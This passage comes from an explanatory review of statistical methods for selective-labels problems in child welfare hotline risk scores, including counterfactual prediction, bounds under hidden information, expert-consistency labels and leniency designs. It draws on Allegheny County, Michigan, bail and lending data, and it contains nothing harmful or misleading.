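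For evidence from outside the method, the researchers looked at what happened after investigations. If staff judge risk reasonably well, the children they later removed should have the highest scores, followed by families they offered services, other investigated families, and families whose calls they closed. The counterfactual scores followed this order. The ordinary model classified more cases as high-risk among the closed calls than in any other group.

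If screeners had investigated only the half of calls that the ordinary model scored highest, they would have closed the calls on nearly 50% of the children who were later removed. With the counterfactual model, they would have closed the calls on 27%. The ordinary model predicted removal slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.48, while the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62. For predicting services, the AUCs were 0.40 and 0.63.

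This is the best evidence in the study that the ordinary model's fault has practical consequences, because the families whose risk it underestimates are the ones a hotline most needs to find. It is weaker evidence that the counterfactual model is good, since an AUC of 0.62 is modest and the check relies on the agency's later decisions as a measure of risk. The check also compares two models of re-referral, so it provides little evidence of how either would compare with the county's removal model.

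### Equal error rates that hide a gap

Developers often adjust a score so that its error rates are equal across racial groups. Coston and colleagues point out that this can make matters worse if the error rates come from observed outcomes. In their illustration, a school offers tutoring while the girls have sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed after being tutored. Adjusting the model to remove this apparent bias would make its predictions less accurate.

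They proved that equality in observed error rates carries over to the counterfactual ones only under a balance condition that they consider unlikely to hold. They then measured the effect on their simulated data, in which 71% of one group and 40% of the other received an equally effective intervention. The original scores had equal counterfactual error rates. After a standard correction for observed outcomes:

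| | Group that received more help | Group that received less help |
|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed miss rate, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual miss rate, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual miss rate, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The miss rate here is the average of 1 minus the score among people who had, or would have had, the bad outcome. The correction removed a small observed gap but created a larger real one, which disadvantaged the group that had received less help. Coston and colleagues did not run this experiment on the Allegheny calls, where error rates were already balanced by race, so they showed that this harm is possible, not that it occurred in the county.

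*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes a method for equalising counterfactual error rates and an attempt to use it on the same Allegheny data. The method adjusts a yes-or-no flag using only the flag and the family's group. When the user gave one kind of error enough weight relative to the other, the best solution was to give every call the same answer. This satisfies the fairness rule by making the error rates identical, but it doesn't help a screener.

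### Facts that a score may not use

A county may want to correct for a fact without using it as an input to the score. Race is one example, because screeners may have considered it but the county does not want the model to. The content of the call is another. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, explain that case management software could not run language models on calls as they came in, and that the county wanted to keep the immediate danger described in a call separate from long-term risk.

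Before training, many developers delete the facts that the final score may not use, which hides information that was recorded. In the paper's alternative, developers first use all the facts, including race and the allegation, to model the decision and the outcome. They combine these models into a doubly robust estimate for each past call, then train the final score to predict that estimate from only the permitted facts.

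The researchers tried this on the same kind of Allegheny data, with over 30,000 calls, but instead estimated how likely the agency was to offer services if it investigated. The average squared error was 0.290 for the usual approach, 0.249 for a two-stage plug-in version and 0.248 for the doubly robust version. They concluded that two-stage methods could help workers identify children at risk.

The improvement is statistically clear, but the scores were still poor. If a model gave every family a 50% chance of being offered services, its squared error would be 0.25, because each prediction would be off by one half. The usual approach did worse than that, and the corrected versions were barely better. Nearly all of the gain came from adding race and the allegation to the first stage rather than from the doubly robust correction.

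### Using screeners' agreement as a label

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue that it is "rarely reasonable" to assume overlap under selective labels. Experts act consistently on the cases they find easy, so the records show only one decision for those cases. For example, a doctor who can rule out a disease at a glance never orders the test. Weighting cannot fix this, but the consistency may itself be informative. The researchers propose treating calls as safe if nearly every screener would close them.

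They used the county's removal label, which is recorded only after an investigation, so they needed every kind of call to have some chance of investigation. They first trained a model to predict the screeners' decisions. If the model estimated a call's chance of investigation at below 5%, they added the call to the training data with the label "no removal". They then used inverse weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

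Their data covered 83,311 referrals of 47,305 children, and they used the first referral for each child. On these real data, the added labels made no difference to overall accuracy. The model could confidently predict many decisions to investigate but few decisions to close, so there were few calls to add. Also, the removal model already gave fairly low scores to the calls that screeners confidently closed.

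To show when the method would matter, the researchers altered the data. They kept the real decisions and outcomes only for calls with a predicted chance of investigation above 90%, and recoded all the others as closed and safe. A model trained only on investigated calls then performed badly on the closed ones, and tests on investigated calls did not reveal these errors. But the recoding guaranteed that the screeners were right about every closed call in the altered data.

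De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended the idea. Only one screener decides each call, and screeners on different shifts receive different kinds of calls, so what looks like general agreement may be one person's habit. The later method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the screener's decision, and keep the calls for which it gives a chance of investigation above 95% or below 5%.
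2. For each of these calls, calculate how the prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the call if a few people drive the prediction or if screeners pull it in different directions. Keep it if no single screener makes any real difference.
3. Label the remaining calls with the screeners' decision, label other investigated calls with the removal outcome, and train one model on both.

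The third step changes what the score means, because the model now treats a kind of call as high-risk if screeners agree it needs a visit, even when no removal followed. De-Arteaga and colleagues intended this because they worried that a score built on removal alone could lead the agency to mainly visit families it will separate and pass over children whom services could protect.

They tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014. Among investigated calls with scores in the top 25%, the model trained on removal did poorly at finding families who were later offered services or against whom investigators substantiated allegations. A model trained only on screeners' decisions found more of these families but was much worse at predicting removal. The combined model did considerably better than the removal model on services and substantiation, and about as well on removal.

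Part of this gain was predictable. Investigators decide whether to substantiate an allegation and whether to offer services, and they work for the same agency as the screeners. A model that learns from the screeners will probably agree better with the investigators, whether or not the investigators are right about the child. All the comparisons also use only investigated calls, so they can't show whether the combined model is better at finding endangered children among the calls that screeners closed.

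The combined labels hardly changed the racial make-up of the high-scoring calls. Calls involving at least one Black child made up 40% of all calls, but 49% of the highest-scoring quarter under the removal model, 50% under the combined model and 52% under the model of screeners' decisions.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Both versions of the method assume that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues state that observational data cannot test this assumption. They simulated what happens when it is false, using patient records from an emergency department. Twenty simulated experts decided which patients needed priority care, and the researchers defined who truly needed it. An ordinary model learned only from hospital admissions, which missed some patients in need, such as those in severe pain. The table gives each model's AUC for true need.

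| Behaviour of the simulated experts | Admissions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guess on some patients, almost always right on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

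The method withstands a good deal of bias. If screeners disagree, or if bias influences their decisions without fully determining them, the calls do not pass the 95% threshold and the model learns from outcomes instead. In the last row, bias fully determines the decisions, so the model learns it as if it were expertise. When the simulation also hid the outcomes of patients the experts turned away, as happens at a hotline, the ordinary model fell to 0.695 in this case and the combined model to 0.594.

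The researchers suggest measuring how much the new labels change the gap in selection rates between groups, as a warning sign of bias. In the simulations, the gap between women and men shifted by 0.59 when all the experts turned away every woman, and by 0.10 to 0.21 in the milder cases of bias. They add that a shift doesn't prove bias, since better labels could also cause one.

The small racial change in Allegheny is therefore mildly reassuring about race, but it doesn't help with shared beliefs unrelated to race. If every screener closed calls from parents in custody disputes, believing that such callers exaggerate, the method would label the children safe, and no investigation would ever contradict that label. Investigating a small random sample of calls could reveal such errors, but none of these methods includes that step.

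### Risk if the call is closed, or removal if it is investigated

The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about what a screener should want to know, as two invented families illustrate. The first is short of money, and neighbours and teachers often call the hotline about the children. A caseworker could arrange help, and removal is unlikely. The second family sees almost nobody, so if a call about them were closed, there would probably be no more calls, but a visit would reveal serious abuse and end in removal. A model that predicts re-referral after a call is closed ranks the first family higher, while a model that predicts removal after an investigation ranks the second higher.

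| | Re-referral if closed | Removal if investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | Coston and colleagues; part of version 1 of the Allegheny tool | Current Allegheny tool; De-Arteaga and colleagues, with added labels |
| Outcome on record for | Closed calls | Investigated calls |
| Overlap required | Some chance of closure | Some chance of investigation |
| Main weakness | A new call may have little to do with harm | Removal reflects the agency's and the court's response |

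Coston and colleagues prefer to predict re-referral because removal records don't measure the risk to a child if nobody steps in. They are right that the score should assume nobody steps in, but their argument doesn't settle whether re-referral is a good measure of what then happens to the child.

The county's reasons for dropping re-referral, such as custody disputes, concern that question. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the label depends on reporting law. From the end of 2014 Pennsylvania required more kinds of people to report suspected abuse, and referrals rose, so a re-referral model trained on earlier records was out of date. The developers expected the change to hurt the removal model too, though less. They also preferred to predict removal because screeners do not decide it, which reduces the chance that staff will make the tool's predictions come true. Chouldechova also co-wrote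 the Coston and De-Arteaga papers, so this is more a case of the same researchers approaching a problem in several ways than a dispute between rival groups.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Version 1 of the tool calculated a removal score and a re-referral score for each child but showed the screener only the highest score. In the department's example, the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. The screener couldn't tell whether that meant an investigation would probably end in removal or closing the call would probably lead to another call. Dropping the re-referral score at least removed this ambiguity.

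Overlap also favours the county's choice of removal as the target. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they could confidently predict many decisions to investigate from the records, but few decisions to close. Nearly every kind of call therefore has some investigated examples, which are needed to predict removal. The calls that worry screeners most have almost no closed examples.

Neither target measures how much an investigation would help. Suppose two families each have a 40% risk if the hotline closes the call, and an investigation would cut the first family's risk to 10% and leave the second's unchanged. A model that predicts risk if the call is closed gives both families the same score. Coston and colleagues accept this limitation for child welfare, where the agency has to respond to any child in serious danger, but they note that an agency trying to do the most good with limited visits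 would need the difference between Y⁰ and Y¹.

The choice of decision is separate from the choice of outcome, although people in the dispute tend to bundle them. The question Coston and colleagues ask could be combined with an outcome that someone other than the agency records, whether or not screeners close the call. Hospital treatment for an injury comes closest to such an outcome. It would avoid the custody disputes that distort re-referral and the agency decisions that shape removal, but serious injuries are uncommon, and the estimate would still depend on there being no hidden information.

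## What can be concluded when screeners know more than the records show

The estimates in the previous section assume that there is no hidden information, but in Allegheny there is some, partly by design. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that screeners work from the call and from hundreds of data items about the people involved, while the score summarizes only the data. The county introduced the score for calls that tell a screener too little. Coston and colleagues report that the county also records the calls, but the model does not use them, partly because the county needs a model that people can interpret.

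Suppose two families have identical records. A grandmother rings about the first, speaks in a whisper and hangs up when somebody enters the room. A neighbour rings about the second and mentions the children's dirty clothes in passing. The screener investigates the first family and closes the call about the second. Because their records match, a model that predicts removal uses the first family to estimate the risk in the second. Weighting can't correct for the investigated families having sounded more alarming, so the model overstates how many of the closed families would have had children removed if investigated. A model that predicts what happens after a call is closed errs in the opposite direction, as in the previous section's example.

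When screeners know more than the records show, an analyst can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and stated assumptions allow. Repeating the calculation under different assumptions is called sensitivity analysis.

### Bounds for 1,000 referrals

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 referrals and investigates 400, of which 60 end in removal. The analyst wants to know what the removal rate would have been if the agency had investigated all 1,000. The records show which of the 400 investigated referrals ended in removal, but not which of the other 600 would have if investigated.

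| Assumption about the 600 closed referrals | Removals among them if investigated | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 600 | 6% to 66% |
| At most as risky as the investigated ones | 0 to 90 | 6% to 15% |
| Also at least a quarter as risky | 22.5 to 90 | 8.25% to 15% |
| Exactly as risky | 90 | 15% |

The first range is 60 points wide because screeners closed 60% of the referrals, and more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

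An analyst defending the 15% ceiling would argue that screeners learn something from a call and use it sensibly, so the families they pass over are on average no riskier than the ones they investigate. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, called "historical rationality", that officials who knew more than the records show decided better, on average, than they would have from the records alone.

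Critics who think screeners respond to the wrong cues would dispute this. A screener might give a well-spoken father the benefit of the doubt, or discount a call from an angry ex-partner who is right. Allegheny's count of deaths and critical injuries gives these critics some support. Of the 21 cases, 10 followed a closed referral, and screeners closed roughly the same share of discretionary referrals. But the numbers are very small, and investigations may have prevented some deaths.

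The 8.25% floor needs the opposite argument, that screeners miss enough serious cases to leave screened-out referrals at least a quarter as risky as investigated ones. Allegheny's records offer some support, since the removal rate for screened-out children there was almost 0.4 times the rate for investigated children. A manager with more confidence in the staff could reply that many of those removals followed a later crisis, which a visit after the first call would not have uncovered. The records also give no reason to choose a quarter in particular. If screened-out referrals were only a tenth as risky, the floor would be 6.9%.

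Both assumptions concern removal, so even a narrow range would leave open whether removal is a good measure of harm.

### Limits on hidden information

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn limits of this kind into a general method for building and testing scores. Among cases with the same recorded facts x, they define δ(x) as the risk in the cases that officials passed over minus the risk in the cases they selected. The analyst states the lowest and highest values that δ(x) could plausibly take. With μ₁(x) for the observed risk among selected cases and π(x) for the chance of selection, the risk among all cases with facts x is:

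μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) × δ(x)

In the example, μ₁ is 15% and 60% of referrals are closed. If the closed referrals are a quarter as risky as the others, δ is −11.25 points and the floor is 15 − 0.6 × 11.25 = 8.25%. Setting δ to zero assumes no hidden information. Allowing δ to take any possible value gives the original range of 6% to 66%.

The simplest way to limit δ is to assume that the risk among passed-over cases lies between a lower and an upper multiple of the risk among selected cases with the same facts. Comparing cases with the same facts can narrow the range considerably. Suppose that 200 of the 400 investigated families had a past case and 50 of those had a child removed, while 10 of the other 200 did. Only 100 of the 600 closed referrals involved a past case. If closed referrals are at most as risky as investigated ones with the same history, they would add no more than 25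 removals from each group. The ceiling falls from 15% to 11%, and a lower multiple of one quarter gives a floor of 7.25%. The assumption is also more demanding, because it must now hold separately for each kind of family, and a critic can challenge it by naming one kind that screeners tend to misjudge.

Rambachan and colleagues show that two other common strategies imply limits on δ. One uses differences between strict and lenient officials. The other uses a proxy recorded for everyone, and assumes that it matches the true outcome as often among passed-over cases as among selected ones. Hospital treatment for an injury could serve as the proxy at a hotline, but this assumption is very strong when the proxy is rare. Suppose that 1% of children in each group are treated for an injury, and that 15% of investigated children are removed, including all those treated. Treatment and removal then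 agree for 86% of investigated children, most of whom had neither. Requiring 86% agreement among the closed referrals forces their removal rate to lie between 13% and 15%. The range is narrow almost entirely because of the assumption, which in this case is close to assuming that screeners have no hidden information.

To build a score with this method, the researchers estimate the upper or lower limit of each case's risk, using a doubly robust correction, and train a model to predict that limit. To test an existing score, they calculate the best and worst performance that the limits on δ allow.

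Their data, from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, covered 372,346 personal loan applications between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Applicants without a loan are probably riskier than those with one, so the researchers set the lower multiple at 1 and varied the upper one. A hotline analyst would usually set the upper multiple at 1 and vary the lower one.

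| Upper multiple | What was estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AUC of a score trained on funded loans | 0.637 |
| 1.5 | AUC of the same score | 0.575 to 0.705 |
| 1 | Average squared error of the same score | 0.143 |
| 2 | Average squared error of the same score | 0.138 to 0.182 |

The squared errors are large for loans that rarely default. Predicting 2% for everyone would give an error of about 0.02, so the comparison matters more than the size of the errors. The AUC range is more troubling because, even if unfunded applicants are at most one and a half times as likely to default as similar funded ones, the score could be barely useful or moderately good.

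The assumption also affects who gets a loan. The researchers trained a second score on the upper limit of each applicant's risk, with the upper multiple set to 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The data can't show which score is better, because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid.

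Their analysis of income groups is the most useful model for child welfare. Among funded loans, the squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The researchers raised the upper multiple until the two groups' ranges overlapped, at 1.69. Someone who doubts the gap must argue that unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded facts. Lending staff could have an informed opinion about that. The AUCs differed little between the groups (0.603 for higher incomes, 0.616 for lower), and their ranges already overlapped at a multiple of 1.25.

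*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) does much the same for gaps in who receives help, with a parameter that limits how far the hidden outcome could have influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the outcomes directly, arguing that it is hard to say how much an unrecorded fact swayed a judge or a doctor. At a hotline, the first approach requires judging how much an unrecorded fact raises the odds of an investigation, while the second requires judging how much safer families are when their calls were closed than when they were investigated. The second judgment seems easier to make, since a county could investigate a sample of closed calls.

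### Trade-offs, worst cases and robust scores

Three papers from 2026 extend the approach to questions that regulators and agencies might ask.

US employment law lets a claimant challenge a selection procedure by showing that a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops a version of this test for algorithms. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong classifications in each group and fairness by the difference between the shares of each group flagged.

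That measure of fairness doesn't depend on the missing outcomes, because an analyst can see whom an algorithm flags without knowing what would have happened to them, but accuracy does. The paper gives a criterion for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no more unequal, whatever the missing outcomes are. Failing this test counts heavily against an algorithm, but passing means only that some possible set of missing outcomes would justify it. The ACLU's auditors found variants of the Allegheny tool with nearly the same AUC, but they could measure accuracy only on investigated families. The test would show whether a variant is better for every possible set of outcomes among the closed referrals. The work is theoretical, and the applications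 are still in preparation.

Average accuracy can hide a few very bad errors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) instead bounds the average loss among the worst-affected cases, such as the worst 5%. For a hotline, these would include children who score low but suffer serious harm, and their outcomes are often missing from the records.

In Mansouri's smallest example, an agency sees outcomes for a quarter of cases, half of them good and half bad. One model always predicts a good outcome and the other always a bad one, so each is wrong in half of the observed cases. If every hidden outcome is good, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases. Its average loss in the worst-affected half is then 0.25, and the second model's is 1. If every hidden outcome is bad, the models' results swap. The records are the same in both situations, so the agency can't tell from them which model is better.

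Mansouri therefore assumes a limit on how much the odds of a bad outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same recorded facts. If the observed risk is 50% and the odds can differ by a factor of two, the hidden risk lies between a third and two thirds. The resulting certificates are ranges that hold, with a stated probability, for all the candidate models at once, so an analyst can choose a model after seeing the results without invalidating the ranges.

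The paper also ranks which hidden outcomes to recover first. Priority goes to cases where the risk is most uncertain and the outcome would most change the measured loss, per unit of cost. Mansouri tested this ranking on LendingClub loans by hiding some of the known repayment outcomes. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A lender or hospital can sometimes recover an outcome by linking records, but a county can't look up what a visit would have found two years ago. It would have to apply the ranking to new calls and investigate some that it would normally close.

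Edmonds and colleagues build a score that works reasonably well even when the decision weights are wrong. Their example is homelessness services, where a caseworker may learn of domestic violence in conversation and never log it. They treat the weights as unknown within a range and choose the score that does best under the least favourable weights. To exclude implausible weights, they also require that the reweighted cases resemble the whole population in their recorded facts and that the weights be consistent with historical rationality.

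The tests used 15 public datasets with simulated decisions, so the researchers knew every outcome. The robust score reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual rates, by up to 28.9% compared with a doubly robust method and up to 9.8% compared with an earlier robust method. The gains in ranking were much smaller. With the strongest hidden information, the rank correlation with the best possible score was about 0.51 for the robust method and 0.49 for ordinary weighting, against 0.88 for a model that saw every outcome. Because the Allegheny tool shows screeners a rank, better calibration alone would do little to improve it. When there was no hidden information, the robust score was less well calibrated than ordinary weighting, with an error of at least 0.074 compared with 0.061.

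None of these three papers uses child welfare or police data, but two other studies come closer to the hotline. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (Kiani, Barton and colleagues, 2023) uses records of child placements, where agencies often know less about children who stay at home than about children they remove. To predict what happens to children who stay, it relies on children who went home within 30 days of removal, because they have full records and then lived at home. This gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it assumes that a quick return means the removal was a mistake. A child may also return because a violent relative has moved out.

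*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, bounds the effect of alternative screening rules. One rule is an "oracle" that investigates the 30% of children who went on to suffer the most harm. No agency could use this rule, but it sets a best case. It outperforms the workers, with or without the algorithm, only if an investigation reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation. The estimate also assumes that families the workers investigated but the oracle would not are no worse off without an investigation. Bounding a rule's benefits therefore requires assumptions about both the effect of investigating and who is at risk.

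### Ranking two tools

A county choosing between two tools may find that the bounds on their performance overlap almost completely. Suppose the agency in the first example tests tools A and B. A tool is right if it flags a referral that would end in removal or doesn't flag one that wouldn't.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 400 investigated referrals | 300 | 280 |
| Right on the 600 closed referrals | 0 to 600 | 0 to 600 |
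| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 30% to 90% | 28% to 88% |

Subtracting one range from the other exaggerates the uncertainty, because it puts A anywhere from 58 points worse to 62 points better. If the tools give the same answer on 590 of the closed referrals, they are right or wrong together on each of them, so those referrals can't affect the difference. A is 20 ahead on the investigated referrals, and the other 10 closed referrals can change that lead by at most 10 either way. A's overall lead is therefore between 10 and 30 referrals, or 1 to 3 points, so A is better whatever the outcomes of the closed referrals would have been. If the tools disagreed on 50 closed referrals, the difference would lie between −3 and 7 points, and we could not tell from the records alone which tool is better.

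In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) use this cancellation to compare a proposed rule with the decisions that staff already make. They used about 48,000 synthetic patient records, modelled on real ones, from a programme for patients with complex needs. They tested whether a score alone would do better than physicians who could see the score, measured by the share of passed-over patients who did not need the programme. Under a stated limit on hidden information, the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The cancellation does not narrow the range for the share of selected patients who needed the programme, because that calculation never includes patients whom both policies pass over.

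Guerdan and colleagues accept that ranges tend to be uninformative without an assumption about hidden information, so someone still has to choose a limit on how much it could matter. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) calls having to set such limits by hand for each dataset a significant limitation. When it applied an earlier method to three synthetic datasets, the ranges were about equally wide regardless of how much hidden information there was.

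An analyst can choose a less arbitrary limit on the effect of hidden information by removing a recorded fact, such as the type of allegation, and measuring how far the estimates move. If unrecorded information, such as the caller's tone, probably matters no more than the type of allegation, that movement is a reasonable limit. The analyst can also report the limit at which a conclusion fails, as Rambachan and colleagues did with their 1.69, so readers can judge whether hidden information is likely to be that strong.

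Reporting a single figure instead also depends on a limit, but one the reader can't see. A county that reported a 15% removal rate in the first example would be assuming that closed referrals are exactly as risky as investigated ones. Its records would fit equally well if closed referrals were half as risky, which would make the rate 10.5%.

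## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers in Michigan

Officials who handle similar cases often decide them differently, and researchers can use that disagreement to learn about missing outcomes. If a rota gives two judges similar defendants and one judge releases more of them, the lenient judge's records show how some of the people the strict judge would have jailed behave when free. The rota also makes the two caseloads alike in unrecorded facts, such as a defendant's manner in court, so hidden information biases this method much less than it biases weighting.

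### Contraction

The bail paper that gave the problem its name, *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called contraction, which compares a model with a judge using recorded outcomes only. Suppose two judges each hear 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss it. To test a model against the strict judge, an analyst would:

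1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since the court knows what all of them did.
2. Rank them by the model's risk score.
3. Jail the riskiest 20 on paper, which leaves 70, the strict judge's number.
4. Count the missed court dates among those 70 and divide by the full caseload of 100.

If 12 of the 20 people the model jails had missed their court date, 6 missed dates remain. The model's failure rate is then 6% of the caseload, compared with 10% for the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. The analyst never has to guess what the people the model jails would have done, because the lenient judge had released them.

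The method needs near-random assignment, judges who differ in leniency, and a lenient judge with a large caseload, since the test uses only that judge's cases. It can't test a model at a higher release rate than the lenient judge's. It also keeps the 10 defendants the lenient judge jailed in jail, so if the model would have released six of them, the 6% failure rate reflects both the judge's and the model's decisions.

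At a hotline that uses removal as its label, the screener who investigates the most calls has the most complete records. Researchers could use contraction to test whether a score is better than other screeners at choosing which of the calls this screener investigated to close, but not whether it would find endangered children in calls that even this screener closed.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the same reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 percentage points in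 the jailing rate.

The paper's better-known estimate is that ranking all defendants by risk would cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. That estimate is weaker evidence because it depends on what some of the people judges jailed would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This again assumes that judges had no relevant information missing from the data, although they report similar results under fairly extreme departures from that assumption.

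They also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and releasing defendants in the order it predicted led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. The information judges had beyond the records seems to have added mostly noise. At least for New York bail, this is evidence against "historical rationality", the assumption in the previous section that officials used their extra knowledge well.

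*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier uses of disagreement between officials as largely heuristic. The paper treats the assignment of officials as an instrumental variable, which shifts the decision but is unrelated to the hidden facts of the case. According to *Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical guide, the two most important conditions are that assignment is as good as random and that it affects outcomes only through the decision under study.

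### Two rotas

Michigan's child protection system has two rotas of this kind. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, used them to ask whether the agency treats Black and white children differently when they face the same risk at home.

The state's hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, so the choice of screener within a given day and shift is close to random. Screeners open an investigation on about 60% of calls. A local office then assigns the case to the next investigator in its rotation, who decides whether to seek removal. Supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator's recommendation. This weakens, at least in Michigan, Allegheny County's argument that court hearings make removal a fairly independent outcome.

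The study covers 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners between January 2017 and June 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators between 2008 and 2019. The periods differ because the state's data on closed calls begin in 2017. The researchers left out sexual abuse cases, which tend to go to experienced investigators, and repeat reports within a year, which often return to the same investigator. After these and other exclusions, they kept 37% of the original 558,434 calls. The findings therefore provide little evidence about families who are reported repeatedly, a group that is very important for a hotline score.

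The outcome is whether the child would be the subject of a new investigation within six months if left at home, which Baron and colleagues call the child's potential for future maltreatment. The records show this outcome for every child who stayed at home, including those whose calls screeners closed, so it is missing only for the 2% of calls that ended in removal. The removal label that Allegheny uses would be missing for the 40% of calls that screeners closed. Using new investigations as the outcome leaves far less data missing, but it doesn't measure what a caseworker would have found by investigating a closed call.

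### Extrapolating to an investigator who removes nobody

A small invented example shows how the method fills the remaining gap. Three investigators receive similar cases.

| Share of children removed | Share of those left at home who are investigated again |
|---|---|
| 6% | 14% |
| 4% | 15% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0% (extrapolated) | 17% |

Stricter investigators remove more of the children who would have come back to the agency's notice, so a smaller share of the children they leave at home are investigated again. Each two-point fall in the removal rate goes with a one-point rise in the rate of new investigations among children left at home. Extending this trend to an investigator who removes nobody gives a rate of 17%. Because the rota gives all investigators similar cases, 17% is also the estimated share of all the children who would be investigated again if left at home.

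Call this figure μ. The removal rate among children with potential for future maltreatment is then:

1 − (share of all children left at home and investigated again) / μ

The next step is to compare two racial groups, which in this example have the same μ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 40 | 30 |
| Left at home and investigated again | 144 | 154 |
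| Would be investigated again if nobody were removed | 170 | 170 |
| Removed children who would have been investigated again | 26 | 16 |
| Removal rate, children with potential | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| Removal rate, children without potential | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The difference in each of the last two rows is an unwarranted disparity, meaning a racial difference in decisions between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The overall figure is the average of the two differences, weighted by the share of children in each row. Here that is 17% of 5.9 points plus 83% of zero, or 1 point.

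The measure and the extrapolation come from Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They estimated that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Michigan suits the method because many screeners and investigators there remove almost no children, so little extrapolation is needed.

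The measure also includes racial gaps that don't come from prejudice. If investigators treated poor families more harshly and Black families were poorer, it would count the resulting gap as unwarranted. A study that compared only equally poor families would miss that gap.

### What the Michigan study found

Baron and colleagues estimate that if every child reported to Michigan's hotline stayed at home, 14.1% of the white children and 12.9% of the Black children would be investigated again. The agency nevertheless investigated and removed Black children more often. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and positive figures mean a higher rate for Black children.

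| Decision | All children | With potential | Without potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener opens an investigation | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Investigator removes the child | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Call ends in removal | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The study's headline finding is that calls about Black children are 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with equal potential. The 55% is the 1.1-point gap in the last row divided by the average removal rate of 2%. At the investigation stage, a conventional regression that controls for the child's age, the type of allegation and similar facts gives a gap of 1.0 point instead of 1.7. That regression can't account for the white children's higher risk.

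The researchers split the racial gap in removals between screeners and investigators. Among children with potential, screeners opened investigations on about 63% of Black children and 59.5% of white children. Multiplying that 3.8-point gap by the 7.6% removal rate among investigated white children gives about 0.3 points. Multiplying the investigators' 5.8-point gap in removal rates by the 63% of Black children investigated gives about 3.7 points. The two add up to the 4.0-point gap in the table. Across all children, screeners account for 12.5% or 18.6% of the gap, depending on the order of the calculation, and investigators account for the rest.

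Screeners' share is small because few investigations end in removal. However, an investigation itself burdens a family, and by that measure the screeners' 5-point gap affects many more people.

### Testing the design

Nobody can prove that assignment was random, but the available checks are reassuring. Recorded facts about a child strongly predicted whether officials would investigate the case or remove the child, but not whether the case went to a strict or lenient official. The checks don't cover unrecorded facts, so the argument that those were also unrelated to assignment depends on how the queue and rotation work.

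Baron and colleagues also assumed that officials affect later maltreatment only by removing children, although an investigation can change what happens in a home. In this sample, investigators recommended services without removal in 6.8% of cases, and families seldom took them up. They estimated the effect of being investigated on potential maltreatment at between −0.6 and 1.4 points, but the standard error was 3 points, so the test could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

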